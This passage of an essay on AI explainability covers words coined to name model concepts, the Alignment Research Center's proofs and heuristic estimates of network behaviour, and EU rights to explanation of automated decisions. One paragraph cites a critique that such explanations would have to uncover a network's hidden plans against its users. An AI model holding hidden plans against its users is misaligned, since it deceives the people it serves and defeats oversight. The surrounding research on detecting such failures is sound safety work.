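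Africa and Holmes (2026) found more evidence of this in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. They coined words for unwanted behaviours, including giving reckless advice about extreme sports, as part of a method for stopping models from learning those behaviours. They asked three models, 90 times each, to give the meaning of the sports word in one word. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", and it sometimes said "risky" or "careless". Gemma's most common answers were "understand", "lied" and "succeed". OLMo mostly said "entity" or "object", which are much closer to the starting word, "thing", than to reckless advice. Yet all three models could use the word to recognise reckless advice in new examples with high accuracy, so they had learned far more about its meaning than their answers showed.

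Plug-in evaluation catches many bad descriptions, such as the synonyms for the "like" word, which scored no more than 5%. But it measures a description's effect on a model, and a description can have the right effect while misleading a person. The long description of the word for wrong answers scored 127%, higher than the word itself. Its instructions were to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with a randomly selected word or a random string of characters. A random string is a wrong answer, but the researchers had asked for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers when they made the training examples, and a person who read the description would expect something closer to gibberish.

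Hewitt also says in the blog post that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned. Until someone does, people should treat a model's account of its own word as a hypothesis and test it on new cases.

### Understanding or only control

Hewitt and colleagues wrote in their first paper that understanding and control are often "two sides of the same coin", but a person can have one without the other. Astronomers understand the orbits of the planets but can't change them, and most drivers control their cars without knowing how an engine works.

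Hewitt and colleagues trained one word to mean answers that Gemini would find more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the word, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. A user can therefore get these answers quite often by using the word, but may have no idea which of two answers Gemini would find more probable. The user knows the word only by semantic deference, as "whatever Gemini finds more probable", much like the newcomer who hears that the lender refuses gloobish applicants.

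The best way to test whether someone understands a machine's concept is to ask them to apply it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model should teach a person one of its concepts in conversation, with examples and quizzes. Researchers would then test how accurately the person predicts the way the model applies the concept to new cases. For instance, a model might explain that it rates flowery responses as good, and the person would then predict which new responses it would rate as good.

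The experiments with coined words measured what models do in response to the words, so they can't show whether people who learn the words understand models better. In a fair experiment, everyone would see the same examples of a concept, and some people would also get a coined word for it, others a description, and the rest neither. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves improved without any names for its concepts, so a word might add little to what people learn from the examples. It might still help them remember the concept and discuss it with others.

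A model can respond to a word without understanding it. In a pilot study with two small models, Africa and Holmes trained words only through requests of the form "Give me a … answer", as Hewitt and colleagues had done. They then tested whether the models could recognise the concept in new answers and compare two answers consistently. Words trained this way failed the tests in 11 of 12 trials. Words trained with direct questions, such as which of two answers showed more of the concept, nearly always passed. If models have to practise identifying a concept before they can use its name properly, people probably do too.

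### Combining familiar words instead

The most natural objection to coining words is that people can already describe new things by combining old words. Hewitt and colleagues mainly reply that such descriptions may be too long to use. Follow-up work only partly supports this reply.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two new words on the language model Mistral 7B, one for answers under 50 words and one for answers suitable for young children. On the same kind of scale that Hewitt and colleagues used, the word for short answers scored 95.5% and a plain English instruction scored 94.8%. For child-friendly answers, the word scored 69.2% and the plain instruction scored 85.7%. When the researchers prompted Mistral to explain the child-friendly word, it occasionally produced other new words,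 including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". Its output described "Poornessily" as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand.

These concepts are easy to describe, so coined words could add little. In *Skill Neologisms*, however, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) found a case where a single word worked better than a description. They gave several language models three worked examples of XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when two digits differ and 0 when they are the same. Adding the word "XOR" to the examples improved the models' accuracy substantially more than adding a full description of the operation did.

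They then tried XNOR, which outputs 1 when the digits are the same. This time neither the word nor the description helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent books, so the models had probably had more chance to learn how to use it. A short word can be better than a correct description, but only for someone who has practiced using it enough. An engineer who uses XOR every day probably benefits from the word in the same way, while a beginner needs the description.

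Hewitt and colleagues also reply that people can combine a new word with existing ones. The evidence from models is mixed. Berthon and colleagues found that words trained separately for different skills worked together without further training. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, for short answers, answers with many numbers, and answers that Gemini finds probable. When they asked for all three qualities at once, the average score was 0.48 out of 1 with the words and 0.39 with examples. But when Park and colleagues used their two words in the same request, the score for child-friendliness fell from 69.2% to 23.4%. Ordinary phrases such as "short and suitable for a child" are much more dependable for people, who have combined these words all their lives.

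### Concepts that may be too complex to learn

A new word makes a concept quicker to mention but no simpler. Hewitt and colleagues accept that new words work only for concepts within a learner's reach, an idea they borrow from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who was interested in what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. They point out that Schut and colleagues chose chess champions as the people most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's concepts.

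An explanation can also be complex because it uses many terms. Hewitt and colleagues argue against trying to understand a network by mapping every part of it, and note that biologists have mapped every connection in a tiny worm's nervous system but still don't understand the worm. A dictionary with a new word for every concept in a large network could have the same weakness. A reader might be able to learn any one entry but not have time to learn enough of them to follow a single decision.

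Whether a coined word is worth learning depends on the audience. An interpretability researcher can spend months learning what one means if the concept it names appears in enough of a model's decisions to justify the effort. A customer who wants to know why a bank refused one loan will rarely have a reason to learn any coined words.

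## Explanations that only machines can follow

Step 3 of the argument assumes that the audience for an explanation of an AI system will always be human, as customers and interpretability researchers are. If a machine can be the audience, an explanation could succeed without using any term that a person knows or could learn.

Palacio and colleagues count whatever other machines consume as part of a verification system, not as explanation. They first define an explanation as the process of describing one or more facts, which one program could easily do for another. They then note that most textbook definitions give the purpose of explaining as making something clear or understandable, and they add that the description must help a human consumer to understand. The textbook definitions support the requirement of understanding, but not the requirement that a human be the one who understands. For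 that, Palacio and colleagues offer only the remark that understanding can be thought of as unique to humans.

Some researchers already design explanations for machine readers. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), AI agents invent prediction models that print descriptions of themselves. A language model then takes the prediction test in place of a person, trying to work out each model's predictions from its description. The agents often kept the descriptions short by putting hard limits on the models, such as allowing a decision tree to be only two questions deep. A person could probably read many of these descriptions too, so they don't show whether a description that no person could follow can still be an explanation.

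The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on making AI systems safe, is looking for explanations that only machines can follow. In *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 statement of its programme, ARC expects neural networks to contain mathematical structures far too complex for people to understand fully. It wants to explain those structures in a formal language, and the explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would then use the explanation to estimate something people care about, such as how often the network will do something catastrophic.

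### Proofs that use knowledge of the mechanism

A formal proof is the strictest kind of explanation that a computer can use. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early project on such proofs, which ARC funded. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time. The researchers aimed to prove a minimum accuracy for each model over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

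Each proof has two parts. A program calculates a figure from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that this program can never give a figure above the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic the program does. The simplest program runs the model on every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy but requires an enormous amount of arithmetic.

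To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models do the task. A transformer gives each item in its input some amount of attention. In these models, raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, whatever its position, and the model then copies the number that gets the most. The program can therefore skip most of the sequences. For example, if the model answers 50 on every sequence that ends in 7 and contains 50 and at most one of 12 and 31, it must also answer 50 on the sequence 50, 12, 31, 7. So the program has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs. Shorter proofs leave out more of the model's detail and use worst-case assumptions in its place.

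They tried 102 strategies in all. The table gives averages for four of them, with the counts rounded.

| Proof | Proven accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run every sequence** | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| **Cubic** | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| **Sub-cubic** | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| **Sub-cubic, attention simplified** | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |

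The last column is the paper's measure of how much people still don't know about the mechanism. It is the number of values someone would have to look up to describe the model completely, if the structure the proof assumes is correct. For the first proof, that means 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally leave fewer dimensions unexplained but prove weaker bounds. The pattern is clearest between the first proof and the rest. It is rougher among the short proofs, and the last one in the table uses more knowledge than the one above it but takes about twice the arithmetic. Better knowledge can also tighten a bound with about the same amount of arithmetic. The sub-cubic proof's bound improved from 34.9% to 70.2% when they accounted for parts of the calculation that barely change with one of the numbers. When they simplified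 the attention calculation to a single dominant pattern, the bounds were tighter for models that came close to having only one.

This relation makes it harder to separate verification from explanation. Running every sequence is pure verification, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), a later study of networks that do arithmetic, dismisses such exhaustive checking because it provides no insight. But a computer checks the cubic proof in the same way, and that proof depends on facts about how the model works.

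Verification can also correct people's explanations. Other researchers had claimed to understand networks that learn the operations of mathematical groups, such as combining two rotations into one. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) gives a fuller account and turns it into proofs. The proofs succeeded for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks where they failed turned out not to work as the account described. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for grading any explanation of a network's mechanism, since a tight bound indicates that the explanation is accurate and one that takes little compute to prove indicates that it is simple.

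### Why proofs fail on larger networks

Someone who doesn't know how the small errors in a simplified model combine has to assume, in a proof, that they combine in the worst possible way. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how this adds up. If one layer of a network can magnify an error by at most a factor *K*, then

error after the layer ≤ *K* × error before it + new error from simplifying the layer.

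Suppose that *K* is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01. After ten layers, the proof has to allow for an error of 10.23, although the real errors may mostly cancel out. The paper's method builds proofs automatically from features that a second network extracts, so nobody has to write a new proof by hand for each model. It gives meaningful bounds for single layers but not for a whole model, even a small one that writes children's stories.

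Researchers can also settle for proving less. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start with something a person has observed on one input, such as which words get the most attention, and prove that it stays true for every input within a certain distance of that one. But most questions people have about a network concern inputs that are not all close together.

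### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing the worst case with a typical case, an idea that ARC had been developing since 2022. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the way mathematicians often guess an answer before they can prove it, by treating quantities as unrelated unless someone points out a connection. A heuristic argument is a chain of such steps that ends in an estimate. The estimate can be wrong, and a further argument can revise it.

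The lender's rule, which refuses anyone for whom 2*a* + *m* is at least 6, is small enough to show the method. If all 20 combinations of card applications (*a*) and house moves (*m*) are equally common, *a* has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.25, and *m* has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. If we presume that the two are independent, the points have a mean of 2 × 1.5 + 2 = 5 and a variance of 4 × 1.25 + 2 = 7. If we also presume that the points follow a bell curve, and put the cut-off at 5.5 because they come in whole numbers, we estimate that the rule refuses about 42.5% of applicants. The true figure is 9 in 20, or 45%.

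We got this estimate from the rule, without deciding any applications. If someone points out that people who move often also apply for more cards, we add four times the covariance of *a* and *m* to the variance and recalculate the estimate. For a network, ARC would do the same layer by layer, and the explanation would list the correlations that the presumption of independence misses.

The method is most promising for rare events. In one of ARC's examples, a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each has a one-in-a-million probability. A researcher would have to run the network on around 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one catastrophe. But if she knew that the conditions were independent, she could estimate each probability separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the three estimates.

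ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it follows from the structure of the network, as opposed to sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and generalising. Suppose a crude argument estimates a program's average output as 0, but the program outputs 1 on each of a hundred random inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would include the hundred known outputs but keep the estimate of 0 for all other inputs until an explanation gave a structural reason to change it. In ARC's view, a mechanistic estimate involves finding the reason for the average, which sampling can only show to exist. This idea of explanation doesn't depend on an audience, since the reason exists whether or not anyone understands it.

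### What ARC has achieved

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released a collection of very small trained networks as test cases. The smallest network the post works through has ten parameters and gives the position of the smaller of two numbers. Its answer depends on the sign of *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ take different values in six regions. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, they differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network goes wrong only when the two inputs are almost equal. Calculating the size of the area where it goes wrong gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

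A person can follow this, and ARC's researchers used it to choose ten weights by hand so that the network never gives a wrong answer. They think they more or less understand a similar network with 32 parameters. They have not managed to understand one with 432, although they know what several of its neurons do.

ARC's main result so far concerns larger, untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of networks with random weights without running them. As in the lender example, they start with the mean and variance of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes them. They also track some of the ways the values depart from a bell curve. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to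 the network's width.

With 256 neurons in each layer, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for those with four. With eight, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling. The method was particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, while sampling would nearly always have given zero.

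These methods still have trouble with deep networks. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a public contest to find better methods, and ARC promised at least $100,000 in prizes. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks in the second phase had 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, and entries closed on 17 October.

These results are impressive as mathematics, but they don't yet show a machine using an explanation. A random network has no learned structure to describe. The program works from the weights, and ARC says that in this case the explanation might as well be empty. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC calls random networks the "base case" and expects trained ones to be much harder, because the method ignores departures from the bell curve that training can make important. An ARC researcher wrote in 2026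 that the group had no non-trivial example of finding and using learned structure that it fully understood.

It is also unclear how anyone would find the right explanation. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by a researcher who had left ARC, points out that the search would have to cover a network's hidden plans against its users, even if these didn't affect its performance in training, without spending effort on every other detail that didn't affect performance. In a 2026 comment on the critique, someone who had returned to ARC writes that the group now has much clearer answers to most of these questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

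### Whose understanding improves?

Suppose ARC succeeds, and a computer uses a vast formal explanation of a trained network to estimate the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. On the understanding-based account, the formal document is an explanation only if it improves someone's understanding, and there are three candidates for who that someone could be.

The first answer is that the document improves nobody's understanding. The person who reads the report learns a number. By Wilkenfeld's definition, the document hasn't explained anything to them, because they never internalised it and the one number they know is not similar in content to a description of the whole network. They are in the same position as someone who accepts the four-colour theorem because a computer has checked the cases. This seems right about the person, and Palacio and colleagues would agree.

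The second answer is that the computer understands. This makes some sense if understanding is the ability to manipulate a representation in useful ways. ARC faced the question when it tried to state its aim precisely. Its first version required only a correct estimate of the network's average output, which an "explanation" could satisfy just by containing the answer. So ARC changed the requirement to make the algorithm do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. Teachers set unfamiliar problems for the same reason. The new version is in effect a prediction test. If a machine passes it only when it has the explanation, it has gained something from the explanation by the same measure that researchers apply to people.

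The requirement also addresses the earlier worry that a file of raw weights would count as an explanation because a computer can read it. ARC wants estimates at least as accurate as those from sampling with the same amount of computation. A program that used the weights only to run the network would just be sampling.

But estimating averages is a narrow ability. ARC's algorithm couldn't repair the network or notice that a question was badly chosen, and many people would say it understands the network no more than a pocket calculator understands tax. A language model that reads a description, predicts from it, answers questions about it and suggests changes has a much better claim to understanding. Anyone who denies that such a model understands needs a reason that doesn't depend on its being a machine. If it does understand, step 3 is false, and so is the comprehensible-terms claim for that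 audience.

The third answer is that a person and a tool understand together. People who need pen and paper for long division can still understand it. But they can explain what each line of their working is for, whereas the person with ARC's report couldn't explain the purpose of any line in it. With the tool, the person can answer questions that they couldn't answer alone, and they choose the questions. Whether to call that understanding seems to be largely a matter of definition. It is more useful to test what the person can still do without the tool.

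Sometimes they can do a lot. *Ken Kunen* (2011) describes how the mathematician Kunen worked with OTTER, a program that searches for proofs. One subject was equations that contain the whole theory of groups, such as this one, which another mathematician, McCune, had found:

[*w*((*x*⁻¹*w*)⁻¹*z*)][(*yz*)⁻¹*y*] = *x*.

Anyone who knows the usual rules for groups can check that the left side reduces to *xzz*⁻¹, which is *x*. Deriving the usual rules from this equation alone is much harder. Programs prove such things by long manipulations of symbols that don't show why they work. Kunen and a colleague examined OTTER's output and found conceptual proofs in it that a person could understand. Wilkenfeld's standard for content is whether someone could have used it successfully. By that standard, OTTER's output may have been an explanation all along, although people understood it only after someone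 had rewritten it.

Nobody knows whether ARC's explanations can be rewritten in terms that humans understand. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) recommends heuristic arguments partly because they could deal with properties of networks that have no compact explanation a human could understand. People do understand the algorithm that reads the explanation. In *Everything we tried*, for example, the contestant 504aldo published an entry that ranked about tenth and listed 25 changes that had not helped, with the reason for each. This is detailed knowledge of the estimator, but it doesn't explain what any particular network is doing.

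### Knowing that and understanding why

For some purposes, it is enough to know that a system has some property without understanding why. A company choosing between two models for the same job can pick the one with the higher proven accuracy. A regulator can set a maximum failure rate and check whether a system meets it. ARC similarly hopes to train networks until the estimated chance of catastrophe is acceptably small, and the training procedure requires only the estimate.

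People need to know why a result holds when they face a question that it doesn't cover. Someone who knows only that one of Gross and colleagues' models is right at least 95% of the time can't say where it will fail, but someone who knows the mechanism can make a good guess. The copying step is unreliable for numbers below about seven, so the model is most likely to make a mistake when all four numbers are that small. Someone who knows the mechanism can also predict that changing the order of the numbers will hardly matter. If users mostly enter small numbers, the 95% figure no longer applies, because the proof assumes that all sequences are equally common.

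How much a person knows also depends on the kind of result. A proof gives them a guarantee if the checking program works, but a heuristic estimate doesn't. ARC doesn't require its algorithm to be able to verify the explanation it reads. Its reason is that the explanation would come from a process that watches the network's training, and the accuracy of the whole method would have to be established in advance. Until someone establishes that accuracy for trained networks, a person who acts on such an estimate is trusting an explanation that neither they nor the machine has checked.

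A person has to understand the words that state a property even to know that a system has it. "The largest of four numbers" is easier to understand than "catastrophic", and in ARC's scheme a detector, perhaps made of several language models working together, would determine which outputs count as catastrophic. A person who hears that catastrophes will be extremely rare then knows only that the detector will seldom flag an output. They are using "catastrophe" by semantic deference, to mean whatever the detector flags, and would need an explanation of the detector to learn more.

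## Explanations owed to the people a decision affects

If a bank refuses a customer credit and she has a right to an explanation, the bank can't satisfy that right with a formal explanation she can't follow, even if a computer might be able to use it. This is the best practical argument for the strict reading, on which an explanation must use words the audience already understands. A refused applicant has limited time to complain and never chose to study credit scoring, so it would be unfair to make her learn a lender's private vocabulary to understand the decision.

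### Why the powerful owe explanations

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) asks who is entitled to an explanation and why. He defines explaining something as communicating information that enables an audience to reach a justified understanding of it. He cites Wilkenfeld's definition but emphasizes the word "justified". Lazar doesn't think followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory have the right kind of understanding of American politics, though they no doubt think they understand it.

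What counts as justified understanding depends on the audience's goals and capacities. If Lazar explains to someone how he built a Lego model of Hogwarts, and they want to build one too, they need to know what to do with the bricks. Lazar therefore can't say what makes an explanation adequate without saying who it is for and why they need it.

Lazar starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Software can concentrate this power. Courts in many parts of the United States use a program called COMPAS when they decide whom to detain before trial, so the head of the company that makes it could affect decisions in dozens of places by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Lazar argues that good decisions are not enough to justify such power. The people who hold it must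 also follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it, and citizens must be able to find out whether they do. He thinks it is almost true by definition that a state isn't legitimate if its citizens can't possibly discover how it makes its decisions or who authorised them, even if those decisions are good.

He concludes that the powerful owe explanations partly to the people they make decisions about, but primarily to the whole political community. If a lender follows an improper procedure but rejects an application that deserved to fail, the applicant may have no complaint, but everyone else can still object to the procedure. The explanation must enable a reasonably competent citizen to tell whether the powerful are acting legitimately. It doesn't have to suit each person's abilities, and the powerful don't have to explain every decision as long as they could if asked.

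Lazar doesn't think this requires technical detail. Australia's Robodebt system sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. A class action later revealed that it averaged people's incomes, a rule Lazar says Australia had deemed unconstitutional in the 1990s. Almost anyone can follow the explanation "It averages your income", and it was enough to show what was wrong. Lazar also wants explanations to reveal what data a system learned from, whether a small change in the input would have reversed a decision, and which people were responsible.

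Another of Lazar's examples is less convincing. A town lets a computer choose 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice, so when a constable tells you to pick up some litter, you can't check whether they have any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any. But a badge would solve the problem without explaining how the computer chose. Citizens can learn some of what they need from a reliable certificate. The people who received Robodebt notices needed more, because they had to know the rule to object to it.

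Some critics say that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high, since a patient would prefer the treatment that works best even if doctors could not explain it. Lazar replies that patients can rely on clinical trials and on doctors who want them to recover. Nobody can run such a trial on a program that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested, because there is no way to find out whether a defendant the judge detains would have been rearrested if released. A lender likewise cannot find out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, and its interests differ from theirs.

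Lazar's standard only partly supports the strict reading. He says that democratic citizenship makes intellectual demands on people, so it might be fair to expect them to learn a few new terms. That view is closer to the middle reading.

### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

Under European law, a person affected by a decision has a right to an explanation. The main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

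Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 12 requires the organisation to give this information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language", particularly when addressing a child.

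This is about as close as the law comes to the strict reading, but an introductory passage of the GDPR says that organisations should also use visualisation where appropriate. A lender could therefore include a chart or table if the applicant could understand it.

The Court compared translations of "meaningful" and found that the word also covers whether the information is useful or relevant. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful" and the Romanian version a word for "relevant", while the English and German words can refer either to how intelligible the information is or to its value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so information that is easy to read but of no use doesn't satisfy Article 15.

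### The customer refused a €10 contract

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian customer, whom the Court calls CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which indicated that she couldn't afford the contract.

CK asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough for CK to understand her score. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough, so CK went back to court.

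The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

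On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result, because they can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. However complex the system is, the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. The Court's press release about the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must also be able to understand how it used them. Neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, since neither is concise and intelligible enough.

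The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose the lender with the points rule refuses an applicant who has two card applications and two house moves. The lender could tell her that it would have accepted her with one fewer application or one fewer move. If she assumes that more applications or moves never help, she can work out the decision for 14 of the 20 possible combinations. She doesn't know the whole rule, but she knows what to dispute if the lender counted a move she never made.

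The ruling does not ban formulas. Most applicants could follow a formula such as "two points for each application, one for each move, refusal at six", and a lender may surely send a harder one with a plain explanation. CK could have used both. The information she received showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the refusal was based on the opposite assessment. She could easily understand the phrase "equal weighting" but could not tell whether it was true. The Court said that if there really were two different results, the company had to explain the difference.

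The Court also ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied people access in such cases.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation in *Article 86*, which the European Commission publishes on its AI Act Service Desk. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final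 decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR may not. It applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

The systems in question are those listed in an annex to the Act, except for one category. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the annex covers uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

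It is less clear when people can start using the right. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in the annex. Article 86 was not postponed, and the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), confirms that the amendment left other start dates unchanged. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, so people may be unable to rely on the article until December 2027. Even then, the Act will generally apply to systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

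BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should also guide the interpretation of Article 86 of the AI Act. BEUC says an explanation must let people recognise possible breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, because they can't complain effectively about a breach they don't know about. This is a sensible reading of the article's purpose, but BEUC overstates the textual support when it says that the GDPR and the AI Act use the same wording. Both use the word "meaningful", but the GDPR refers to the logic involved, while Article 86 refers to the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A person could learn both the role and the main elements without finding out what data the system was trained on.

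### A duty is not a limit on understanding

These laws specify what an organisation must give a particular person. They don't support the comprehensible-terms claim, which is about what can make an AI system more explainable at all. Similarly, the requirement that medicine leaflets be in a language patients can read doesn't imply that pharmacologists learn nothing from technical papers. The Court held that a formula alone was not enough to meet Dun & Bradstreet's obligation to CK. It did not decide whether the formula could improve anyone's understanding, and the expert in Vienna evidently thought it could.

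The duty to explain a decision to the people it affects does not imply that every explanation of an AI system must use terms humans understand. That would follow only if every explanation had to satisfy a person with a right to one. This requirement would exclude far too much, including the chess positions that taught grandmasters some of AlphaZero's ideas, because they would not satisfy most refused loan applicants.

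An organisation can also have a duty that it is unable to fulfil. Suppose a credit-scoring network relied on a category that no human phrase could express. Since complexity is no excuse, a company that couldn't explain its decisions plainly would seem to be breaking the law, and might have to stop using the network. The duty would then limit which systems companies may use, without making any of them easier to explain. Even without describing the category, the company might still be able to tell applicants what would have changed the result, which it can find out by altering an entry in the application and running the network again.

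### When an expert reads the formula

Suppose Dun & Bradstreet sends CK only the formula. She can't follow it, so she takes it to an expert, who tells her that her score was low mainly because of her address. She now understands the refusal better and can contest it. But the company has not met its legal duty to give her an intelligible explanation. She had to get one from an expert, which few people would pay for over a €10 contract.

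The company would have met its duty if its own expert had studied the formula and written the same explanation for CK, as long as the explanation was accurate and complete enough. It wouldn't matter that the expert had worked from a technical account CK couldn't read.

An independent expert might instead tell CK only that the formula is sound and the refusal was correct. Lazar would call this a mere justification, because the expert tells her that the decision was acceptable but not how the company reached it. CK may find this reassuring, but she still doesn't know which facts to dispute, so it doesn't fulfil the duty either.

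When CK hires the expert herself, the formula also makes the system more explainable to her, even though she doesn't understand its terms, because the expert could not have explained the refusal without it. A defender of the comprehensible-terms claim can answer that the expert's words explained the refusal, and that at least one human understood the formula's terms. Both points are correct, but the second means that technical terms can help a layperson as long as someone else can interpret them, so it doesn't support a general demand for plain words.

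Experts and representatives have a larger role in Lazar's theory, because he thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the community. If publishing the details of a system would help people cheat it, he would allow its operators to explain it to the public's representatives instead. A country's armed forces, for example, should explain their use of AI to elected representatives in a secure setting. Most citizens would then never see the explanation and would have to trust their representatives' judgement, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a competent citizen be able to tell whether power is legitimate. Lazar could reply that citizens choose their representatives and can replace them. That reply would not apply to CK, who did not choose the court-appointed expert and who has her own right to an explanation under the GDPR.
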